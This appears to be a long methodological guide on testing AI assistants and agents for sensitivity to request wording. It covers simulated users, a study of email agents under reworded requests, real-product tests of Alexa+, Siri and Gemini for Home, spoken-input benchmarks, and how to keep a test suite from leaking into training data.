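In a running conversation, two wordings can lead to different questions and offers, so by the third message the tester is no longer comparing responses in the same context. A sensible compromise is to replay the conversation up to the reworded message and let it run from there. The replay gives each wording the same context, and the rest of the conversation shows whether the user ends up with a table and Ana with a text.

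### Who plays the user

When a conversation runs freely, the simplest way to answer the assistant is a script with a fixed answer to each question the tester expects, such as "Four" for the party size. Scripted answers are the same for every wording of the request and cost nothing, but they fail if the assistant asks something unexpected, such as whether anyone needs a high chair. In a small suite, the tester can answer such questions by hand and add the answers to the script.

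Large benchmarks often have a language model play the user. The model can answer any question the agent asks, but it is a more helpful customer than most people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulated user. Simulated users tended to give more details up front and complain less. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

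If the assistant misses a hint in a paraphrase test, a cooperative simulated user may repeat the request in plain words, and the test passes even though the assistant didn't understand the original wording. The tester can instruct the simulated user not to do this, but it may not follow that instruction. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs on customer-service tasks.

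The choice of model to play the user also affects the results. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference is as large as many effects of wording, so the same model should play the user for the base request and all its variants.

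Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulated users and a smaller set with people. But people's verdicts can't replace checking the final state of the database. In the study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some of the checks may have been wrong, but a customer who reads "Your flight is booked" also can't see an error in the database.

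### What a change of style did to email assistants

*Lost in the Request*, published in October 2026 by Chen and colleagues, is the most detailed study so far of how wording affects tasks that take several steps. They reworded requests to email assistants along five style axes (directness, formality, length, emotion and grammar), with two versions for each axis. Four of the ten versions were plain rewrites that served as controls. They also converted the requests into Indian, Colloquial Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English.

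GPT-5.4 mini wrote the style variants. For the six marked styles, it proposed six candidates at a time, each with a different approach. A program rejected any candidate that lost a number or another protected detail. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the variant still asked for the same thing, whether it had the intended style and, for most of the marked styles, whether a person might have written it. Two researchers labelled 120 variants by hand and agreed with each other on every judgement of meaning and on 80% or more of the others. A rule-based program produced the varieties of English and left names, times and addresses unchanged.

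The researchers used three benchmarks. They took 400 questions from EnronQA, which the assistant answers by searching an email archive. They took the 50 harder conversations from ToolTalk and replayed them as described above. They also took 90 email tasks from WorkBench, each of which the agent has to complete from a single request. The main model was GPT-5.6 Terra. The first row of the table gives its scores with the original wording, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 5% level.

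| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Long and rambling | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Control: direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Control: short | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
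| Control: calm | −0.5 | +1.3 | −1.9 |
| Control: grammatical | 0.0 | −4.8 | −2.6 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Indirect requests were the only style that significantly lowered all three scores. On ToolTalk, the model's successes fell by more than two fifths. The drops on EnronQA were much smaller, perhaps because an assistant that only answers questions doesn't have to work out which action the user wants.

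The table contains 42 comparisons, so about two asterisks would appear even if wording had no effect. After Holm's correction across all 42, the losses from indirect and formal wording remain significant on ToolTalk but not on WorkBench ($p$ = 0.002 and 0.003 before correction). Holm's correction is strict, and the WorkBench losses are in the same direction as ToolTalk's, so they are probably real. The sizes of the losses are uncertain, with a 95% interval for indirect wording of 11 to 35 points on ToolTalk and 4 to 18 on WorkBench.

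The other two models scored lower than GPT-5.6 Terra on the original ToolTalk requests, and indirect wording lowered their scores too. GPT-5.4 mini fell by 19.7 points from 37.3%, and Kimi K2.6 by 14.3 points from 39.3%. Formal wording lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 16.7 points but Kimi K2.6's by only 3.5, a drop that may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran WorkBench only on the main model.

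Long requests caused a different problem. When the researchers gave the EnronQA assistant an older search method that matches words, rambling requests lowered the main model's score by 26 points because the extra words pushed the right email out of the search results. With better search, the drop was only 3 points.

### The agents mostly left work undone

A lower score on ToolTalk or WorkBench could mean that the agents did the wrong things or that they did too little. On ToolTalk, recall of the required calls fell by 11.3 points with indirect wording and by 10.3 with formal wording, while the incorrect-action rate did not change significantly with either. The success rate fell further than recall because a conversation fails if even one required call is missing.

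With formal wording, the share of WorkBench tasks in which the agent made no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, or about 11 of the 90 tasks. This accounts for nearly all of the loss of accuracy. Unwanted changes to the databases fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, so a test that measured only harmful actions would have shown an improvement.

With indirect wording, the agents made no call in only 1.5% of tasks, but their calls matched the expected ones less often. Matching calls are a weak guide to whether a task succeeds, however. Casual wording reduced the match even more than indirect wording did, yet it barely changed the share of tasks that ended in the right state.

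An agent that makes no call may have understood the request but replied with a question such as "Shall I send it now?", and a WorkBench task has no user to answer. The Luigi's record allows one such question, so a tester who finds more missing actions with formal requests should read the replies and answer any reasonable question before counting the action as omitted.

### Is the request hidden in the sentence?

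Chen and colleagues suggest that indirect and formal wording make it less obvious what the user wants done. In "Book a table", the main verb of the sentence names the action. In "I should be grateful if you would book a table", it has moved into a subordinate clause, and in "Four of us would love to eat at Luigi's" it is gone. The researchers checked how often the original main verb was still the main verb after rewording:

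| Wording | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Formal | 27.4% | 15.5% |
| Long and rambling | 35.5% | 14.4% |
| Casual | 54.7% | 19.3% |

The ToolTalk column fits the explanation well, since the two styles that hid the verb most often also lowered scores the most. The WorkBench column fits less well, because rambling requests hid the verb slightly more often than formal ones but lowered scores by only 1.9 points, compared with 12.2 for formal requests. Something else about the formal variants must have contributed.

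The instructions for writing the formal requests include suggested openings such as "Could you please confirm…" and "I wanted to check…", which suit a question about an email better than an order to delete one. If some of the formal WorkBench requests began that way, an agent may have taken them as requests to check something first. The validation should have caught any real change of meaning, but GPT-5.4 may have accepted wording that would lead an agent to check before deleting something.

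A tester can test the explanation directly with two variants that differ only in the position of the verb, such as "Please book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7, then text Ana the time" and "I'd like you to book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7, then text Ana the time."

### How far to trust the losses

GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the variants, and its hints may be vaguer or more elaborate than a real user's. The losses therefore don't predict how often users' own hints fail.

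The controls also affected the scores. Shortening the ToolTalk requests lowered the score by 9 points, although the instructions were to keep the meaning. Chen and colleagues note that the requests were already terse, so shortening them further may have removed something useful. The loss suggests that part of the effect of the other styles could come simply from having a model rewrite the request. The remaining three controls changed the ToolTalk score by between −4.8 and +1.3 points, which is small compared with the 22.4-point change for indirect wording but not compared with the 9.3-point change for ungrammatical wording.

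Only 64 of the 90 indirectly worded WorkBench variants passed validation, mostly because hiding the action also tended to hide which email or other record the user meant. But the published comparison counts all 90 tasks. If the other 26 used the original wording, the loss on the 64 valid variants would be about 15 points instead of 10.7. If they used the rejected variants, some of the failures may have been the right response to an unclear request.

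Memorisation could also inflate the losses. Styles and Miller warn that WorkBench's tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Such exposure would help a model more with the original wording than with a new one.

The varieties of English are the least realistic part of the study, because the program deliberately applied every feature it could to create a worst case. Seshadri and colleagues studied real speakers using GPT-4o. It completed 50.6% of online shop tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English, and the gap remained after they controlled for age, education and experience with AI. The participants wrote their own messages, so the groups may have differed in what they told the agent as well as in grammar. Among younger participants, differences between the United States, India,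 Kenya and Nigeria were not significant.

### A study that found smaller losses

Rabanser and colleagues also tested paraphrases in conversations with several steps. On the airline tasks of *τ-bench*, they told the simulated customer to keep to the style of the paraphrase in its later messages, and most of the leading models lost little accuracy. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the same kind of paraphrase markedly reduced the accuracy of several models.

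They suggest that an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading rarely leads it to a wrong one, while a web search can proceed in many ways. This can't be the full explanation, because ToolTalk's assistant also has a limited set of 28 functions, and indirect wording still lowered its score by 22 points.

The paraphrases probably explain the difference. In their main results, Rabanser and colleagues used paraphrases that imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and fragments such as "latest census pls". The closest style in *Lost in the Request* is the casual one, which lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 4 points on ToolTalk and by almost nothing on WorkBench. Both studies suggest that agents with a fixed set of functions handle sloppy requests fairly well, but only *Lost in the Request* tested hints and formal letters. A tester with room for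 only two variants of the request to book Luigi's and text Ana would learn more from a hint and a formal version than from two casual ones.

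## Running the suite on a deployed assistant

Someone testing an Alexa speaker in a kitchen can't set the clock, load a saved restaurant directory or read the tool calls, as the tester could in the setups described so far. They hear the reply and can check afterwards whether Luigi's has the reservation.

### What the tester no longer controls

If a smart speaker books a table for five when the user asked for four, speech recognition may have got the number wrong, or it may have transcribed "four" correctly and a later step lost it. The booking may also go through a linked account with an outside service such as OpenTable, and a broken link can look like a failure to understand the request. The device's location affects which Luigi's the assistant finds.

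Memory is harder to deal with. In its announcement of Alexa+ (2025), the version of Alexa built on language models, Amazon says the assistant remembers what users tell it and can continue a conversation on another device. After several bookings for four, such an assistant might fill in the party size from memory, and a variant would pass even if the assistant had missed the word "four". Switching to a second speaker doesn't guarantee that the assistant starts without memory of the earlier bookings.

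The product also changes between runs. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more* that Google's second update in November 2026 fixed bugs in follow-up commands and in stopping music. A tester who ran the base requests before that update and the variants after it would have compared two versions of the assistant. Google announced this update, but companies can change an online service without telling anybody.

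### A procedure for real products

The test record described earlier still applies, but the tester has to look up much of the starting state instead of setting it.

1. Create a test account and link only the services that the requests need. Check each link with one simple request.
2. Write down the device, software version, location and settings.
3. Just before each run, check that Luigi's has a free table for four on Friday at 7 and that the account has no reservation there. Work out which date "Friday" means today.
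4. End the previous conversation and delete whatever the assistant has remembered. If the product doesn't allow this, use a separate account for each wording.
5. Draw the order of the wordings at random. If the base request always comes first, it always gets the cleanest account.
6. Type the request if the product accepts text. In a separate run, play a recording of it.
7. Save the sound, the assistant's transcript, its replies, the screen and the time.
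8. Look for the reservation in the booking service, whatever the assistant said about it.
9. Cancel the reservation there and check that it has gone.
10. Repeat all the wordings on at least two other days.

If the tester runs every wording each day, an overnight update affects all of them, so the tester can still compare wordings within each day. The runs add up quickly. Ten base requests, each with a hint and a formal version, make 30 wordings. Testing each one typed and spoken on three days takes 180 runs, or nine hours at three minutes per run.

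Alexa+ has a website and a phone app, so a tester can type to it. If the typed request works and the spoken one fails, mishearing is the likely cause, but the website and the speaker may also run different software. The transcript can often show whether the assistant misheard. It is less reliable with a model that processes sound directly, because the transcript the user sees may come from a separate recogniser.

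Some actions can't be undone. The tester can send Ana's text to a second phone of their own, but a taxi costs money once the driver has set off. For a request like that, it's better to stop at the assistant's final question and count the run as correct if the question contains the right details. Even a cancelled reservation can lose a restaurant a customer, so the tester should ask Luigi's first.

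### Pogue's 135 requests to Alexa+

In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* (August 2026), the technology reviewer David Pogue described giving 135 tasks to Alexa+ on a new Echo Show, a speaker with a screen. Many came from Amazon's list of things to try. Alexa+ got about half of the tasks right. Calendar requests worked perfectly, and he ordered an Uber by voice without trouble. Several of the failures had little to do with language.

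One of them began when Pogue asked for a plumber. Alexa+ asked when he needed the work done and displayed four possible answers, including "ASAP". Pogue said "ASAP", and Alexa+ replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." He guesses that it heard "Hey Shaq". The reply fits that guess so well that a recognition error is by far the most likely cause. Pogue points out that Alexa+ had just offered four answers and could have listened for only those.

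The food order failure looks similar, but the fault came at a later step. Alexa+ told Pogue that Little Thai Kitchen delivered through both Grubhub and Uber Eats, and asked which he wanted. He named Grubhub four times, and it kept repeating that both were available. Two of its replies also said that it would use Grubhub, so it had recognized his answer and found the slot value. Perhaps the program never saved the choice.

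"Take Five" is the most misleading case. Pogue asked for Dave Brubeck's recording and got a different piece by the Wes Montgomery Trio. When he complained, Alexa+ announced the right title and artist but played Gerry Mulligan. On the third attempt, it played nothing. A tester scoring only the audio would record a wrong song title. After hours of troubleshooting, Pogue found that Alexa+ had treated his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for particular songs. The requests worked after he removed the account and added it again. Rewording them could not have fixed the problem. Opening Spotify's own app wouldn't have revealed it, so the check in step 1 has to go through the assistant.

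Pogue deliberately reworded one request. Amazon's list suggests telling Alexa that "the pizza for cheese lovers is fresh out of the oven", so that it passes on the message playfully. He said the sentence, and Alexa+ answered, "Sounds delicious." Amazon's press office told him to begin with "Announce that". When he did, the Echo played back a recording of his voice.

Pogue counts this as a second failure, and it was one by the promise on Amazon's list, but the two wordings failed differently. Alexa+ treated the first as small talk, which is reasonable for a remark about pizza. With the second, it chose the right intent and made an announcement, but not in its own words. The second wording would have passed if the expected result had been only that the household hears the message.

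Amazon replied that Pogue's account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having" and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs, but its statement gave no success rate to compare with his. Both Amazon's claim and Pogue's result could be true, because customers who mostly set timers and play music will see fewer failures than someone working through a list of new features. His rate is therefore a poor estimate of everyday performance, but it's fair to expect an assistant to do what its maker suggests.

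### What a second wording would have added

Because Pogue worded nearly every task only one way, his score can't show how many outcomes depended on the phrasing. Amazon says Alexa+ understands colloquial expressions and half-formed thoughts, and a tester can check that claim only by giving Alexa+ the same task in plain and colloquial words.

A second request would also have narrowed down the causes:

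| What failed | Second request | If it works, the likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| "ASAP" | "As soon as possible" | Recognising that one word |
| "Grubhub", as an answer | "Order from Little Thai Kitchen on Grubhub", in a new session | Handling the answer to its own question |
| "Play 'Take Five' by Dave Brubeck" | The same, with "on Amazon Music" added | The link to Spotify |
| The sentence about the pizza | "Let everyone know the pizza for cheese lovers is fresh out of the oven" | Choosing the intent when the request is only a statement |

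Adding "on Amazon Music" changes a detail as well as the wording, so the request isn't a variant. It is still useful here because it keeps the same song and avoids the suspect account. Pogue's four answers about Grubhub are weaker evidence than they look, since they all came from one conversation that may already have been stuck.

### How much speech adds to the errors

Spoken requests most often go wrong on names and numbers. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, systems that transcribed names and codes more accurately tended to complete more tasks in all three areas covered.

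BFCL Audio, a spoken version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, measures how speech input affects tool calls. According to Salesforce's announcement of *BFCL Audio* (2025), researchers there and at Berkeley rewrote typed requests as casual speech, had several speech programs read them aloud, and transcribed each recording with three different recognisers. Models working from the transcripts typically scored 10–20% lower than on the typed leaderboard, largely because they mishandled dictated names and other exact values. One recogniser, for example, spelled Liam Neeson's surname "Neeeson". Scores fell further for models that processed the audio directly.

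The version of *BFCL Audio* presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has about 6,200 tasks and adds noise, accents and stumbles in speech. Noise lowered every system's score, and even the best lost about 10%. The worst errors gave no sign that anything was wrong, such as booking a flight to Boston for a user who had said Austin. Users can miss such errors if the assistant just says "Done".

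An assistant can get a spoken value wrong because speech doesn't always convey spelling. One request names the file `final_report.pdf`, but the underscore may not be spoken. The benchmark lets the assistant ask about spellings, and a simulated user answers if the question concerns a value on a prepared list. A tester can do the same for a restaurant with an unusual name. The expected result should allow a question about the name when the request is spoken, though the assistant shouldn't need to ask when it is typed.

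The 10–20% drop reported by Salesforce mixes the effect of speech with that of rewording, because the spoken requests had new carrier phrases. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, kept the words the same. They had speech programs read out 313 typed requests in six voices and gave them to models that accept sound. They also tried transcribing the recordings first. These are the accuracy scores of three models:

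| Model | Typed | Spoken | Spoken, then transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

These models scored between 1.8 and 4.8 points lower on spoken requests than on typed ones. When a model succeeded on the typed request and failed on the spoken one, the most common error was calling the right function with a wrong slot value. This accounted for 57% of such failures for the Gemini model. In another 26%, it made the wrong decision about whether to use a tool, which better transcription might not fix. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because the Gemini model had 229 of them in 1,878 spoken runs (12%), but its average score fell by only 2.6 points.

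In the same study, rewording lowered scores far more than speech did. When language models made the typed requests vaguer, Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 62.2 to 37.6. But vague requests may leave out details that the expected tool call contains, so some of those failures could be reasonable responses.

The two studies differ on noise. Laskar and colleagues added traffic, café and other background sounds and found that performance fell only modestly, but they tested only one model this way. They also regard their synthetic voices as easier for models than real callers. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2026) used 452 conversations recorded by 47 people, including their natural hesitations, and the best model passed 54.65% of them. One difficulty was keeping track of speakers' corrections.

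For a small suite, two or three people with different accents can record the requests. Each should record both the base request and the variant, or a difference between speakers will look like an effect of wording. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents in simulated phone calls, similarly recommends that future tests vary the accent, noise and device while keeping the task the same.

### The new Siri and Gemini for Home

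Nobody appears to have published a test with paired wordings and checked results for Gemini for Home or for the new Siri, which Apple released in September 2026. Reviewers have mostly tried many different requests. Pogue gave the new Siri 125 requests, and Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) mentions surprising successes and a few failures, especially in connecting to apps such as Health. These results can't be compared fairly with those for Alexa+, although they sound much better, because there was no common set of requests. Jones (2026), in *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, repeated demonstrations from Apple's launch event with questions about personal data. This is a useful check of whether the demonstrations work for someone else, but it mainly changes the slot values.

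Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* comes closest to a repeated test. Its writer tried the same set of old demonstration requests on Siri in 2018 and on a preview of the new version in 2026. The earlier Siri had always had trouble with "near my office" in a request for a romantic Italian restaurant, and the new one handled it flawlessly. Because the wording stayed the same, the improvement must come from the product, its data or chance. But the requests had been public for at least eight years, and one success with a famous sentence doesn't show how Siri handles other ways of asking.

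### Keeping the suite useful

A suite can detect changes like this if the tester reruns it at every announced release. Running it monthly as well will catch some of the unannounced releases. If the score drops, the tester should first repeat the failed cases and check the linked accounts.

Failures that users report make good new cases. The tester could turn the Grubhub loop, for example, into a base request in which the assistant offers two delivery services and the user picks one. It needs variants such as "the first one" and a contrast request such as "neither". Adding only failures makes the suite harder over time, so a falling score might not mean a worse assistant. The tester can keep a fixed core of cases for comparing releases and report results on the new cases separately.

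Cases that every version passes take time to run and don't help tell versions apart. The tester can retire most of them from the regular run and repeat them once or twice a year in case an update breaks something. Cases about actions the user can't undo should stay in the regular run, however often the assistant passes them. Retiring easy cases lowers the average score, so the tester should recalculate the old versions' scores without those cases before comparing old and new versions.

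### When the developer has seen the wordings

Once a suite is public, its sentences can get into an assistant's training data, because the developer either adds them directly or collects a web page that contains them. The assistant may then learn to handle those sentences without getting better at others.

Guichard, Ruane and colleagues (2019) describe an early test of chatbots by paraphrase in *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases*. They built AirlineBot, a chatbot with six intents such as booking and cancelling a flight, and trained it on ten requests per intent that people had typed in an online survey. A program then made paraphrases by replacing one word at a time with a synonym. In a trial, judges rejected about half or more of the paraphrases that the program had classed as valid, so the researchers had people select from its ten best suggestions for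 each request.

The scores cover only paraphrases of requests that AirlineBot had already understood. It recognised the intent in 72% of cancellation requests paraphrased with ordinary synonyms and 36% of those paraphrased with informal ones, such as "nix", "scrub" and "axe". It often mistook a cancellation for a booking.

The researchers then trained a second version with paraphrases of the training requests added, and a third with 15 more survey requests per intent instead. The table gives the share of requests for which each version recognised the right intent, averaged over the six intents from the published figures:

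| Training data | Ordinary synonyms | Informal synonyms | Other survey requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 88% | 80% | 82% |
| With paraphrases added | 94% | 93% | 78% |
| With more survey requests added | 87% | 80% | 88% |

Adding paraphrases improved the scores on paraphrases but not on the requests that people had written themselves, where the fall from 82% to 78% may be chance. The test paraphrases came from different base requests than the training ones, but the same program made both, so AirlineBot could pass by learning the synonyms the program used most often. A tester who saw only the first two columns would conclude that AirlineBot had become much more robust.

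Training on paraphrases can help. Sengupta and colleagues' model got much better at hand-written variants after training on machine-translated ones, and the training and test wordings came from different sources. Guichard and colleagues also recommend adding paraphrases to real requests when real requests are scarce.

The tester needs to hide part of the suite from the developer to find out whether an improvement extends to new wordings. RVtech's *Audio2Tool Leaderboard*, for example, ranks models on spoken commands using a private set. It's best to assign each base request to the public or hidden part at random, together with all its variants and contrast requests. If "Reserve a table for four at Luigi's" is public and "Get four of us into Luigi's" is hidden, a developer who fixes the first may also fix the second by accident.

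Running hidden cases on a deployed product sends them to the company, so they don't stay hidden for long. With Pogue's permission, Amazon's engineers went through his entire history with Alexa+. The tester should replace some of the hidden cases before each major run and move the old ones to the public part. The replacements need to be about as difficult as the originals, which the tester can check by running both on an assistant that hasn't changed, such as a saved open-weight model. If the public score rises from 70% to 90% over several releases while the hidden score stays near 70%, the developer has probably tuned the assistant to the published wordings.
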